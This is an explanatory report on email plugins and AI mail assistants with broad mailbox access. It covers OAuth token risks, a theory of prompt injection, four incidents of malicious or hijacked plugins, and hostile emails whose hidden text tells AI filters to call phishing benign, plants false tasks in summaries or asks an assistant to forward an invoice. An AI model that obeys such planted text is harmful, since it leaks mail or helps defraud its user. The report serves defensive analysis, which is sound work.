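# Email plugins with broad mailbox access: prompt injection, malicious plugins and the limits that permissions and isolation can set

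## How a plugin gets into a mailbox and what it can do there

An email plugin is third-party software that a user has allowed to access their mailbox. In this report, the term includes a translation button inside Outlook, a travel service that looks for flight confirmations, and the connection that lets a chatbot search Gmail. Many newer plugins are assistants, in which a language model reads mail for the user and may make tool calls. A tool call is a request for software to carry out an action, such as searching the mailbox, opening a web address or sending a message.

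*Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts* (2021) surveyed 432 Google users and found that 52% remembered giving at least one third-party app access to their account. Participants worried most about apps seeing personal details such as their email address, and less about apps reading their email, even though the mail itself is worth far more to a thief.

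A plugin with this access can do harm in two ways. The plugin itself may be malicious or taken over by an outsider, or a legitimate plugin's model may follow instructions that a stranger has written into an email. In both cases, the possible damage depends largely on the permissions the user first granted.

### One click on "allow"

When a Gmail user signs up for a service that sorts and summarises mail, the service sends the user's browser to a Google page, where the user logs in, reads a list of the permissions the service requests and clicks "allow". The service never sees the password. According to Google's guide for developers, it receives an authorization code, which its server exchanges for an access token. This token, called an OAuth token after the standard that governs the exchange, lets the service use the account until the token expires or someone revokes it. Each token is limited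 to one or more scopes, which are named permissions such as reading all mail or only sending it.

Access tokens are short-lived, so the service will usually also ask for a refresh token, which it can use to obtain new ones. In *Implement server-side authorization*, Google tells developers who build on Gmail to store the refresh token, generally in a database on their own server, so that the app can work while the user is offline. Google shows the permission dialog again only if the app changes its identity or the scopes it asks for. A single approval can therefore give an app access to a mailbox for years. *OAuthHub* (Li, Tian and Jin, 2026) reports that most providers let an app's access lapse only after the app has not accessed the data for six months, so the access of a plugin that checks for new mail every morning does not lapse through disuse.

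Most apps don't seem to need this freedom. Li and colleagues examined 62 apps from Google's marketplace for workplace software, not all of them for mail. They judged that 43 had to fetch data only at installation or when the user did something, and that 50 asked for more data than their task required. These counts are estimates, because the researchers had no access to the source code and inferred each app's needs from its description. Developers also can't always ask for less. One travel feature needs only flight confirmations but has to request every message because Gmail offers no permission closer to what it needs.

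The plugin's server uses the token to request a list of messages from Gmail and download the ones it selects. If the plugin is an assistant, its software then passes the text of those messages and the user's request to a language model, which writes a summary or makes a tool call.

Copies of the mail now sit in several places. The original stays with Google. The developer's server may keep whatever it fetched, and if another company runs the model, that company has received the text too. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, mail retrieved by its assistant Claude stays on Anthropic's servers with the chat it belongs to until the user deletes the chat. OpenAI warns that disconnecting Gmail from ChatGPT does not delete existing chats or saved memories. It schedules deleted chats for permanent deletion within 30 days, with exceptions for security, legal duties and data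 it has already de-identified. Revoking any plugin's token has a similar limit. Google tells users that an app they remove can no longer reach the account, but that they may have to ask its developer to delete the data it already holds.

The token poses a separate risk from the copies. Anyone who obtains a valid access token can generally make the requests it permits, which is why Google advises developers to keep tokens out of web addresses, where they can end up in poorly secured log files. A refresh token usually works only with the app's own credentials, but a web service tends to store both on the same systems. So the people who could use the token include the developer, any employee who can read the database, an intruder on the server, and anyone who later buys the company.

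### Who runs the code and who holds the token

Plugins differ a good deal in how many parties a user has to trust.

| Kind of plugin | Who runs the code | Who holds the token |
|---|---|---|
| Add-in inside the mail program | The mail program, which loads the code from the developer's web server | Often no one outside the mail program, which mediates access; an add-in can request a token for wider access |
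| Connected web service | The developer, on its own servers | The developer |
| An assistant's own connector | The AI company | The AI company |
| MCP server on the user's computer | The user's computer | The user's computer |
| MCP server on the internet | Whoever operates the server | The operator |

An Outlook add-in consists of a short settings file, called the manifest, and a web application that the developer hosts. Microsoft's *Outlook add-ins overview* explains that Outlook loads the application into a sandbox, a browser component isolated from the rest of the program, typically while the user is reading or writing a message. None of the code stays on the device, which is safer for the device but also lets the developer change what the add-in does without the user installing anything. Some add-ins can access more than the open message. Microsoft's *Privacy, permissions, and security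 for Outlook add-ins* sets out four levels of permission, the highest of which covers the whole mailbox. Older "COM" add-ins, which still run in the classic Windows version of Outlook, put code on the machine itself.

The mail sorter in the example above is a connected web service, so its developer runs everything and keeps the token. With an assistant's own connector, such as those for Gmail in ChatGPT and Claude, the AI company takes the developer's place and normally runs the model as well. Fewer companies see the mail, but it is added to whatever else the user has told the assistant. According to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may also share relevant parts of a conversation with an app the user has connected, and that app's provider handles them under its own terms.

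An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an assistant through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work between a host, which is the assistant application, and servers that each provide particular tools. The host keeps the full conversation and should pass each server only what it needs. This protects the conversation from an MCP server that handles email, but it doesn't protect the email itself, which the server needs to do its job.

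Where the Model Context Protocol (MCP) server runs matters more, because it affects who holds the tokens that give access to the mailbox. A local server is a program on the user's own computer and, according to MCP's security guidance, runs with the same privileges as the assistant application that starts it. GWS Connector (2026), for example, stores its tokens in the computer's keychain and sends requests straight to Google, so its developer never holds the tokens. The messages it fetches still go to the model, which may run in a company's data centre. A remote MCP server that links an assistant to Gmail connects to Google as a separate app, and its operator holds the token, much as a connected web service would.

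### Why a model can take an email for an order

Ordinary mail software stores and displays a message without acting on its meaning. A language model has to work with the meaning, and it receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of the email as one stream, "glued together", as Simon Willison (2025) puts it in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. The model may then treat text in the email as an instruction from its user, a problem that Willison, a software developer who writes widely on AI security, named prompt injection. Security writers often call it "indirect" when, as here, the attacker has no access to the assistant and only writes something that it will later read. Willison distinguishes prompt injection, in which the user is the victim, from jailbreaking, in which someone persuades a model to break its maker's rules.

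Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Programmers learned to prevent that by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never interprets data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that the same fix isn't possible for language models. A model predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component with real powers that an outsider can manipulate it into using on the outsider's behalf.

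Developers attach labels that mark which text came from the user and which from a tool such as a mailbox search, and they train models to respect the labels. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages in different labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal state. When they applied the classifier to text whose style and label disagreed, the internal state mostly matched the style. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. Although this is only a correlation, it is a strong one, and it suggests why a model can mistake an email for the user's own words despite its label.

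Models do not obey every planted instruction. Their responses vary from one run to the next, and training has made them more likely to resist. Willison (2026) reports a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models. The test used a coding tool with an automated check on its actions, which is quite different from an assistant with a mailbox, and Willison wanted more independent confirmation before calling the problem solved. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) calls resistance to such attacks a "hard, open problem".

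### A hostile plugin and a hostile email

A malicious plugin can steal mail without prompt injection, because the user has already given it access and its code can send copies elsewhere. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* describes an unofficial MCP server for the Postmark email service that reportedly began doing this after an update. Such a plugin may still do its advertised job. The attacker must either write a plugin that people want or gain control of one they already use.

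A hostile email, meaning one written to make an assistant act for its sender, requires much less of the attacker, who needs little more than the victim's address. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks an agent to deal with overnight emails, and one of them tricks the model into finding bank statements and sending them to the attacker. A hostile email can also reach the model without a request from the user, and before the user has seen it, because ChatGPT offers some users tasks that start when new mail arrives in a connected Gmail account.

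Before language models, strangers could attack a plugin by email only if it contained a programming mistake. *XSS Vulnerabilities in Cloud-Application Add-Ons* (2019) describes Microsoft's own translation add-in for Outlook, which displayed translated text without disarming any program code in it, so a hostile email could run code inside the add-in. Fixing such a mistake stops the attack. Prompt injection doesn't need a mistake, because the model processes the hostile text as it would any other. Coding errors can still make prompt injection worse. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) recounts an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in which gaps in the product's link filtering let the data out. Microsoft has since fixed the vulnerability.

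Malicious plugins and prompt injection call for different remedies. Vetting developers, reviewing code and revoking tokens address malicious plugins. But an assistant from a trustworthy company can pass every such check and still be exposed to prompt injection when it reads a malicious email.

### What reading alone gives away

A plugin that can only read mail, not send or delete it, can still give an attacker access to the user's accounts on many websites. The attacker can ask a site to reset the user's password and then open the message that the site sends. *A Longitudinal Study on Web-sites Password Management (in)Security* (2019) concludes that an attacker who can read the mail can get into the account whichever kind of emailed recovery the site uses. The owner may never notice if the site emails the existing password. If the site sends a reset link instead, the old password stops working,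 but the owner may assume that is a glitch.

Login codes sent by email carry the same risk. *SMS Goes Nuclear* (2021), a study of how online accounts depend on one another, found that emailed codes and links were the second most common way to prove one's identity, after codes sent by text message. It found that hardware security keys and biometric checks were the safest methods, so a stolen mailbox does not give access to every account. The study also notes that old mail reveals which services a person uses, whom they know and what they have been doing lately, which can make a later fraud more convincing.

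A plugin with broad mailbox access can also read messages from people who never saw its consent screen, including a friend's medical news, a client's contract and a colleague's complaint about the boss.

### Three conditions for data theft

Exfiltration means moving private data to someone who is not entitled to it. Willison argues that an assistant is vulnerable to exfiltration when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

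A mail assistant meets two of these conditions by design. It has access to private data because its purpose is to read the mailbox. It takes in untrusted content because anyone can write to an email address, and an assistant that skipped mail from strangers would miss much of the mail that people want help with. Even if it read only mail from known senders, an attacker could break into one of their accounts and write from there.

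The last condition is an outbound channel, meaning any route by which data can leave the assistant, such as sending mail. Claude's Gmail connector could at first only search and summarise. Tom's Guide's *Claude can now send Gmail emails* describes the update that let it send, reply and forward, with the user's approval unless the user has switched on Auto mode. Removing the ability to send mail would not be enough to stop data leaving, because a web request, or an image that loads from an outside server, can carry data in its address. The channel can also belong to a different plugin. A user who connects a read-only mail tool and a web-browsing tool to the same assistant creates all three conditions, even though neither tool meets all three alone.

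The trifecta describes theft through a hostile email. A malicious plugin that runs on its developer's server doesn't need a separate outbound channel, because the mail is already on that server. A hostile email can also do damage without theft, for instance by making a summary false or getting the assistant to delete messages. Willison thinks the outbound channel is usually the easiest of the conditions for theft to remove, because an assistant can lose some of its routes to the outside and remain useful. He welcomed Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting from 2026 that limits outbound network requests by fixed rules rather than a model's judgment. OpenAI says that injected text can still reach the model and distort an answer when the setting is on.

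## Incidents in which email plugins were malicious or taken over

In four incidents from 2025 and 2026, attackers misused a plugin or the access users had given it. One publisher used its own package against the people who had installed it. In another case, a stranger took over an abandoned Outlook add-in. In the other two, intruders stole OAuth tokens that Salesloft and Context.ai held for their customers. None of these attacks used prompt injection. Less theft of mail has been proven than the press coverage might suggest, and only in the Salesloft case have investigators confirmed that someone used a plugin's access to read particular mailboxes.

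### postmark-mcp: a hidden copy of outgoing mail

Postmark is a service that companies use to send email from their own software. In 2025 it had an experimental MCP server on the code-sharing site GitHub that let an AI assistant send mail through a Postmark account. Postmark had not published that server on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. On 15 September 2025 someone else uploaded a copy to npm under the same name, postmark-mcp.

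The postmark-mcp package had less access than a typical email plugin because none of its tools could open an inbox. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) reproduces the package's code, which used a token for the user's Postmark account and gave the assistant four tools. Two sent mail, and the other two fetched templates and delivery statistics.

No evidence has emerged that someone else took control of the package. The Hacker News (2025) reports that version 1.0.16 came out on 17 September, two days after the first upload, with a new line of code that blind-copied outgoing messages to an outside address. Koi, the security company that found the line, thinks the address belonged to another of the publisher's projects, but the publisher never explained it.

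The assistant could not detect the change. It supplied a recipient, a subject and some text, the package added the hidden address, and the assistant then received confirmation that the message had been sent. Better training against prompt injection would not have helped, because the hidden address never appeared in the model's input.

According to Snyk's timeline, the first version appeared on 15 September and version 1.0.18, which already copied mail, on 17 September. All 15 clean versions were therefore released within about two days. That left little time for the tool to become part of developers' daily work, as Koi says it did after 15 versions that worked perfectly. Users probably trusted Postmark's name more than the package's record.

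The publisher received outgoing mail, not the contents of anyone's inbox. Koi's statement that the package copied "every email" is slightly too broad, because in the code Snyk published, the extra line is in the ordinary sending tool but not in the one that sends from templates. Outgoing mail can still reveal a lot, since a reply may quote the message it answers and the stolen copies included any attachments. Snyk warns that the copies could also have contained passwords or links that open other accounts.

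Koi's monitoring software flagged version 1.0.16 because the package had begun to behave differently. Koi asked the publisher about the change, but the publisher did not answer and deleted the package from npm. Koi published its findings on 25 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The next day the vulnerability database OSV published *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), in which Google's open-source security team also records that the package turned malicious in version 1.0.16. Deleting the package from npm stopped new downloads, but copies already on people's computers would keep sending mail to the hidden address until their owners removed them.

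The best-known figure from this case is Koi's estimate that 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day went to the publisher. Koi calls it a guess and shows the working:

- 1,500 downloads a week × 20% in active use = 300 organisations
- 300 organisations × 10 to 50 emails a day = 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day

The number of downloads is the only measured figure in Koi's estimate, and it is a weak basis for the others. The Hacker News reports a total of 1,643 downloads for a package that was online for about ten days, so 1,500 a week is close to the package's total and not a steady rate. Some of those downloads were of a clean version. Automated tools also download packages from npm, and one company may download the same package many times, but Koi counts every copy in use as a separate organisation. Koi offers no data to support the 20% figure or the number of emails it assumes each organisation sent.

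The true number could be far below Koi's range. All of these messages went through Postmark's service, so the company could presumably have counted them, but it gave no figure in its public statement. Neither Koi nor Snyk names an affected user.

Postmark has since released its MCP server as an official npm package under the name of its parent company, ActiveCampaign. Only the owner of such a name can publish packages under it, so an impostor can't use the exact name, though a careless user could still install a package with a similar one.

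### AgreeTo: an abandoned add-in at a stranger's address

AgreeTo was a meeting scheduler that its developer published in Microsoft's add-in store in December 2022. Microsoft reviewed the add-in's manifest, which gave the address of a web application on a server that Microsoft did not control. Whenever a user opened the add-in, Outlook fetched whatever that address was serving and displayed it in a panel beside the mail.

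Under this arrangement, Microsoft has no fixed program to approve. According to Koi's co-founder Idan Dardikman, Microsoft has no control over what the address returns after the review (The Hacker News, 2026). The arrangement also helps developers, who can fix a bug for all their users at once.

AgreeTo's manifest requested the ReadWriteItem permission, the second highest of the four levels available to Outlook add-ins. A scheduler needs this permission to insert proposed times into a message the user is writing.

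The developer then lost interest. Koi traces the decline through AgreeTo's companion Chrome extension, which received its last update in May 2023. By July 2024 users were complaining that the product's website had expired. Google removed the extension in February 2025, but Microsoft's store kept listing the Outlook add-in. Its manifest still pointed to an address at Vercel, a company that hosts websites. That address had become free when the developer's project there disappeared, and a stranger claimed it.

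Anyone who opened AgreeTo's scheduler now saw a fake Microsoft login page inside Outlook. The page collected the user's email address and password, sent them to the attacker through the messaging service Telegram, and redirected the user to the real Microsoft login. Most people would probably have assumed they needed to sign in again. The attacker did not have to submit anything to Microsoft, persuade anyone to install an add-in or obtain AgreeTo's original code.

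The attacker had poorly secured the channel that collected data from such pages, so Koi's researchers were able to get in and download it. The data came from more than 4,000 victims and included passwords, card numbers and answers to bank security questions. The researchers notified victims where they could. Microsoft had removed the add-in by 12 February 2026 and told The Hacker News that it had taken further steps to protect customers who might be affected.

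The figure of 4,000 is a count, unlike the daily total in the Postmark case, but we can't tell from it how many people AgreeTo harmed. The same attacker ran at least 12 sets of fake pages imitating banks, internet providers and webmail services, and Koi describes the add-in as just one of the operation's channels. The Hacker News nevertheless attributes all of the more than 4,000 stolen credentials to the add-in. Microsoft's store doesn't display installation numbers. The Chrome extension had about 1,000 users, which hints that the add-in's share of the stolen credentials may have been modest, although people could install either one without the other.

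Koi also argues that the theft could have been much worse because ReadWriteItem gave the attacker full read and write access to users' email, including the ability to read an inbox silently or send messages from the victim's account. According to Microsoft's documentation, however, ReadWriteItem covers only the item that the user is viewing or writing, including its attachments. An add-in needs the highest permission level, ReadWriteMailbox, to search folders, open other messages or send mail through Exchange, Microsoft's mail system.

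So the attacker could have read or altered the message in front of a user who opened AgreeTo, but the permission did not let them search older mail. However, some add-ins let the user pin their panel so that it stays open, and Microsoft provides an event that fires in a pinned add-in when the user selects a different message. A hostile add-in could use this event to collect each message the user selects. Koi doesn't say whether users could pin AgreeTo's panel.

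The limit that Microsoft describes was real, but it did not apply to the fake login page, which didn't need the ReadWriteItem permission. Any add-in, even one with the lowest permission, can display a page in its panel, and a stolen password may open the entire mailbox if the account has no second login check.

Koi suggests that Microsoft repeat its review when an add-in's address starts returning different content, verify who owns the domain, and flag add-ins that haven't been updated for a long time. Flagging old add-ins would have been the simplest way to catch AgreeTo. Reviewing every change would be a lot of work because ordinary web applications change constantly. Checking domain ownership might have missed the takeover, because Vercel owned the main domain throughout and only its customer at that particular address had changed.

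### Salesloft Drift: tokens stolen from the developer

In 2024 Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams, bought Drift, a chatbot for company websites. One of Drift's features, Drift Email, reads replies to marketing messages and keeps the mailing list up to date. The messages it processes include automatic responses and bounced messages, according to *Drift Email*, a page in HubSpot's app directory. To process mail in a customer's Google mailbox, Drift held an OAuth token for that mailbox.

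Salesloft hired Mandiant, an incident-response company owned by Google, to investigate the breach. According to Mandiant's findings in Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the intruders had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, where they downloaded code and added a guest user. They then entered Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other systems. In early September, The Hacker News (2025) reported that nobody yet knew how they had got into the GitHub account.

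With the stolen tokens, the intruders could connect without going through Drift. Salesloft told its partners that genuine Drift traffic came only from a known set of internet addresses, and to treat any successful connection from elsewhere as suspect. Its list of the attackers' addresses includes rented cloud servers and exit points of Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. A service that accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's own addresses would have made the stolen tokens much harder to use.

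Mail was a minor part of this campaign. The intruders mainly wanted records from Salesforce, where companies keep customer information, and they searched those records for passwords and keys to other services. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), writing for Google in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, date that activity from about 8 to 18 August. On 9 August someone also used stolen Drift Email tokens to read mail in what they call "a very small number" of accounts on Google Workspace, Google's package of mail and office software for organisations.

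Larsen and colleagues state that the tokens let the intruder reach only the accounts that customers had specifically connected to Drift, and no others at the same organisation. If a customer had connected only a shared marketing inbox, the intruder could not use the tokens to reach its executives' mail.

When Google published its first report on 26 August, Salesloft maintained that the campaign had not affected customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, 19 days after the intruder read the mail, Google's investigators confirmed that email tokens had also been stolen and told all Drift customers to treat every token stored in Drift as compromised. Google revoked the Drift Email tokens, disabled the connection between Workspace and Drift, and began notifying administrators.

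Elastic, a software company that used Drift, gives a rare account from the customer's side. It began its own investigation after the public disclosure, although it had not been notified that the incident affected it. It found one mailbox that the intruder may have been able to read through Drift Email. Its staff scanned that mailbox, found a small number of incoming messages containing passwords or keys that might still have worked, and warned the customers concerned. Elastic could not say whether anyone had opened those messages, so it confirmed exposure but not theft. The passwords and keys apparently belonged to customers who had sent them to Elastic and may never have heard of Drift.

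Google's "very small number" deserves more weight than most of the figures in these incidents, because Google runs the mail system and can see which tokens were used on it. Google has not published the exact number or said how many messages the intruder read. The Hacker News reported in September 2025 that 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them, but that figure covers the whole campaign, including the much larger theft from Salesforce, so it can't be used to work out how many mailboxes the intruder entered.

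Salesloft eventually dated the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September 2025. Although the intruders already had access, for much of that time a customer who checked Drift's reputation, permissions and published security certificates would have found an established product from a legitimate company.

### Context.ai and Vercel: from one employee's token to company systems

In June 2025 Context.ai released its AI Office Suite, in which AI agents made presentations, documents and spreadsheets and could act in other applications if users let them. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one employee of Vercel, the hosting company from the AgreeTo case, signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer. Context.ai adds that Vercel's own settings appear to have allowed an employee to give such broad access to its Google Workspace.

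Neither company says what "Allow All" included. It may have covered Gmail, but their statements don't establish that.

Trend Micro, a security company, traces the intrusion to about February 2026, when Lumma Stealer, a type of malware that collects saved passwords and login sessions, infected Context.ai. In March, Context.ai found an intruder in its cloud systems. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike, notified one customer it had identified as affected, and shut down the systems that ran the office suite.

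Context.ai concluded only in April, after receiving information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably copied some of its users' OAuth tokens before the shutdown. Shutting down a server does not revoke tokens that someone has already copied from it.

According to Vercel (2026), the attacker used the access gained through Context.ai to take over the employee's Google Workspace account, and from there got into the employee's Vercel account. The attacker then moved into Vercel's internal systems and read environment variables that customers had not marked as sensitive, which Vercel stored in a form that its systems could turn back into plain text. Environment variables are settings that a program loads when it runs, and they often include database passwords and keys for other services.

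Vercel and Context.ai agree on the route the attack took, but each emphasizes the other's failure. Vercel says the incident began with the compromise of Context.ai, while Context.ai points to the employee's "Allow All" choice and Vercel's settings. Both accounts can be true, since this route would have been closed if Context.ai had kept its tokens safe or if Vercel had prevented staff from granting that much access to an app it had not approved.

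Neither company reports that the attacker read any mail, though someone who controls a Workspace account can normally open its Gmail. The attacker might have used a login link sent by email to get from the employee's Google account to the Vercel account, but neither company describes that step in its statement. The incident is good evidence that an intruder can use a plugin's token to get deep into a company's systems, but weak evidence about the theft of mail.

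Vercel disclosed the breach on 19 April 2026 without saying what had first alerted it. Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026) reports that Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, said the company had contacted Context.ai to help establish the full scale. Vercel first identified what it called a limited subset of affected customers, then searched more of its logs and found a small number of additional accounts that the attacker had compromised. The search also found other customer accounts with signs of a break-in that Vercel considers unrelated. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October.

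These descriptions presumably rest on counts from Vercel's logs, but Vercel has not published the totals. Its one rough figure for the wider breach is that the compromise of Context.ai's app potentially affected hundreds of users across many organisations, meaning that their tokens were at risk. Context.ai says only that the intruder probably took "some" users' tokens, and neither company has said how many of those tokens the intruder used.

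### Approvals that outlived what people had approved

These incidents show that plugins have been turned against their users in practice, and that attackers can do this without deceiving a language model. They also show that checking a plugin once gives weak protection. Anyone who read the code of postmark-mcp 1.0.15 would have found it harmless. Microsoft approved AgreeTo three years before Koi found that a stranger had taken it over. The employee who trusted Context.ai may have been right about the company's intentions, but could not have known that an intruder would later copy its tokens.

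Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined the public registry of MCP servers as it stood in August 2026. Of its 21,643 servers, 8,900 had published more than one version, and about 51% of those had changed their description, software packages or web addresses between versions. At least half of the servers that changed did so on the day they first appeared, so a user's initial review could be out of date the same day. Repeating the review after every change would help only if it checked the right thing.

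Kraishan also found that 370 servers, or 4.2% of those with several versions, had moved to a different host while keeping the same name in the registry. An installed assistant receives no notice of such a move. Kraishan does not claim that any move was malicious and thinks most were surely routine, but neither the registry nor the user's software can tell a routine move from a takeover. Kraishan recommends that assistants record the original host and warn the user when it changes.

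That warning would be useful, but it would not have caught either of the hostile plugins that Koi found. AgreeTo's address stayed the same when its owner changed. The hidden line in postmark-mcp did not change the server's name or the inputs that its sending tool advertised to the assistant. Kraishan notes that the registry keeps no record of tool definitions and proposes that it should. That record would have been the same before and after version 1.0.16, because the change was in the code behind the tool.

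The four case reports don't show how often plugins become malicious, because they include only attacks that somebody noticed and chose to publish. Victims see almost no sign that their email is being blind-copied, and Elastic learned of its exposed mailbox only because it went looking after someone else's announcement. This suggests that other cases remain undiscovered. On the other hand, Koi discovered two of the four and sells software that monitors plugins, so it has a commercial reason to search hard and to describe its findings in alarming terms.

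Koi called postmark-mcp the first malicious MCP server seen in real use and AgreeTo the first such Outlook add-in. Both claims may be correct, but that could be because malicious plugins are rare or because few people have been looking for them. Koi notes that the security firm MDSec showed in 2019 how an attacker could use an Outlook add-in to keep access to a mailbox. Nobody has established whether criminals ignored the idea for the next seven years or used it without being caught.

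A rate would also require a count of the plugins in use and of the people using them. Microsoft's store doesn't publish installation numbers, npm counts downloads rather than users, and Google and Vercel haven't published how many accounts were affected. Laboratory tests can measure whether a hostile plugin would get past a store's reviewers or its users, but not how many people have one installed. Kraishan's 4.2% can't be used as the rate because it counts changes of host among MCP servers of every kind. Most of those changes were probably harmless, and many had no connection to email.

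## Hostile emails seen in circulation

Companies that filter mail can observe hostile emails more easily than anyone can observe malicious plugins, because they scan their customers' incoming messages. Since 2025, several of them have reported emails containing hidden text that the sender apparently wrote for a language model. Most of these senders wanted a security filter to classify a scam as harmless. Some wanted to distort the summary an assistant gives its user, and at least one wanted an assistant to forward an invoice.

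### Text written for the security filter

In a 2026 report by the security company Mimecast, cited by IT Brew, 55% of the organisations surveyed used AI to detect threats, up from 46% the year before. An AI email filter reads text from strangers, as a mail assistant does, so a sender can try prompt injection on it. Because the filter only classifies messages as safe or dangerous, a successful injection lets a phishing email reach the inbox but does not itself take anything out of the mailbox.

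An early example dates from 6 September 2025. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes an email that posed as an invoice from Booking.com and contained a large block of hidden text. Part of the text was an instruction for any language model to classify the message as benign. The rest was irrelevant remarks in several languages, which StrongestLayer, the security company that reported the email, thinks were meant to confuse scanners. The attachment exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched in 2022, and it downloaded a file containing another injection. SC Media writes that the attack used prompt injection to bypass AI scanners, but it doesn't identify any scanner that let the message through.

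Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, write that attempts to get a harmless verdict from AI security tools make up "almost all" of the prompt injection that Sublime Security, which sells email protection, was seeing in real mail by mid-2026. They also describe a more elaborate campaign, in which a fake shared document led to a page that stole passwords. The email included text that imitated technical data from a web browser, apparently so that an AI filter would mistake it for part of its own working material. Sublime's filter flagged the messages. It detected the injection as well as ordinary signs of phishing, such as a sender with no link to the target company and a button that led somewhere other than a document service.

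Sublime has not given a usable figure for how common prompt injection is in all the mail it scans. Bertiger and Wescott, who work there, wrote in May 2026 that they seldom saw the kind that makes headlines, in which a model breaks its rules, and put it at "less than 1%". They did not say what this was a percentage of. They probably meant the injections they find, since even half a percent of all email would be an enormous number of attacks. That reading would also agree with Scholten and Filar's "almost all".

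### Hidden text with no instruction in it

Sublime also uses a broad definition of prompt injection. One of Bertiger and Wescott's examples is a fake cloud storage notice with the text of a real Adidas newsletter hidden inside it. Another is a health insurance scam that contains a passage from a romance novel. Neither added text contains instructions for a model. The senders hoped that many harmless words would outweigh the suspicious ones. Spammers tried this on statistical filters long before language models existed.

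Sublime calls this "indirect" prompt injection and uses "direct" only for attempts to make an assistant do something. Both are indirect in the usual sense of the word, so anyone comparing Sublime's figures with other research has to allow for the difference.

Estimates of how well this padding works also conflict. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026), Barracuda, another email security company, identified more than a million phishing emails that used it to get past filters. Wescott told IT Brew of "a few dozen" unique cases in one week, but added, "We did not see it work." However, Sublime is badly placed to notice a success, because it would have recorded any message that completely fooled its filter as harmless.

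Microsoft (2026) found that a count of suspicious messages can be misleading. Its researchers searched customers' mail for instructions hidden in characters that mail programs don't display. At first they mostly found harmless messages, including tests sent by security researchers and messages with the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which use the same characters. Then the daily count rose from about 21,000 on 8 February 2026 to more than 1.3 million on 9 February, and stayed high on weekdays for about three months.

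The researchers examined a sample of these messages and found no instructions to an AI, although this had looked like a huge wave of prompt injection. Someone was sending business-loan scams in bulk and using the invisible characters to disguise words that filters check for. The mail went out through ActiveCampaign, the marketing company that owns Postmark, so it came from servers with a good reputation. Microsoft reports that its other checks, which did not depend on spotting the invisible characters, still flagged over 99% of the messages.

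Figures for the growth of prompt injection need the same caution. Addison (2026) reports in *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* that the number of customer installations with signs of possible injection rose by 90% after the security company Darktrace began looking for them in late 2025. Darktrace scores each message for clusters of prompt-like wording and gives extra weight to hidden text. Addison acknowledges that the company can't always be certain what a particular case was. Addison also doesn't give the starting number, so the rise could be from 10 installations to 19 or from 1,000 to 1,900.

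The text of an email doesn't always show whether its sender intended prompt injection. TechNadu's *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection in Email Phishing* quotes a researcher who studied a phishing email from August 2025 and thought its hidden text closely matched the language of prompts. The researcher could not be certain of the sender's intent, and said the text might instead be meaningless filler or a false flag.

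### One email with two lures

On 7 October 2026 Barracuda described a campaign whose emails tried to deceive both the recipient and the recipient's assistant. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the email looked like routine internal correspondence. It had the same address as sender and recipient, and it came from a public-sector domain, which helped it past filters that judge a message by its source. The visible part included the password for a protected attachment, so a person could open the file but a conventional scanner might not be able to inspect it. Opening the file would lead to stolen login details or malware.

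The hidden part was there in case the recipient overlooked the email. It could make an assistant describe the message as legitimate or urgent in its inbox summary, which could lead the user back to it. In another of Barracuda's examples, an invoice email contained hidden instructions for the assistant to add a false priority task to its summary, asking the user to change a supplier's payment details. An employee who trusted the summary might then wire money to the attacker.

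Closing the assistant's outbound channels would not stop either attack, because the harm occurs when the user believes the summary and acts on it.

Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. Mascellino describes what the hidden text could make an assistant do but reports no case of an assistant doing it. The invoice with the false task comes from a list of real-world examples, along with a CV written to fool recruitment software. The article gives no date or victim for either.

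### A hidden request to forward an invoice

The clearest attempt to make an assistant act is an invoice fraud that Sublime observed on 22 October 2026 and wrote up four days later. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes the case. The emails contained invoices for around $88,000 in the name of a North American cybersecurity company. The sender posed as the chief executive or a co-founder of the target organisation, usually wrote to its financial controller, and added a fake earlier conversation and a 10% discount that was about to expire.

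The email to the financial controller resembled older invoice frauds, except that it also contained a hidden instruction to forward it, with its PDF unchanged, to what looked like an accounts-payable address at the same organisation. The people who pay the bills would probably trust an invoice from the controller's mailbox more than one from a stranger. The fraud could therefore succeed if the controller believed the email, or if an assistant forwarded it without the controller reading it.

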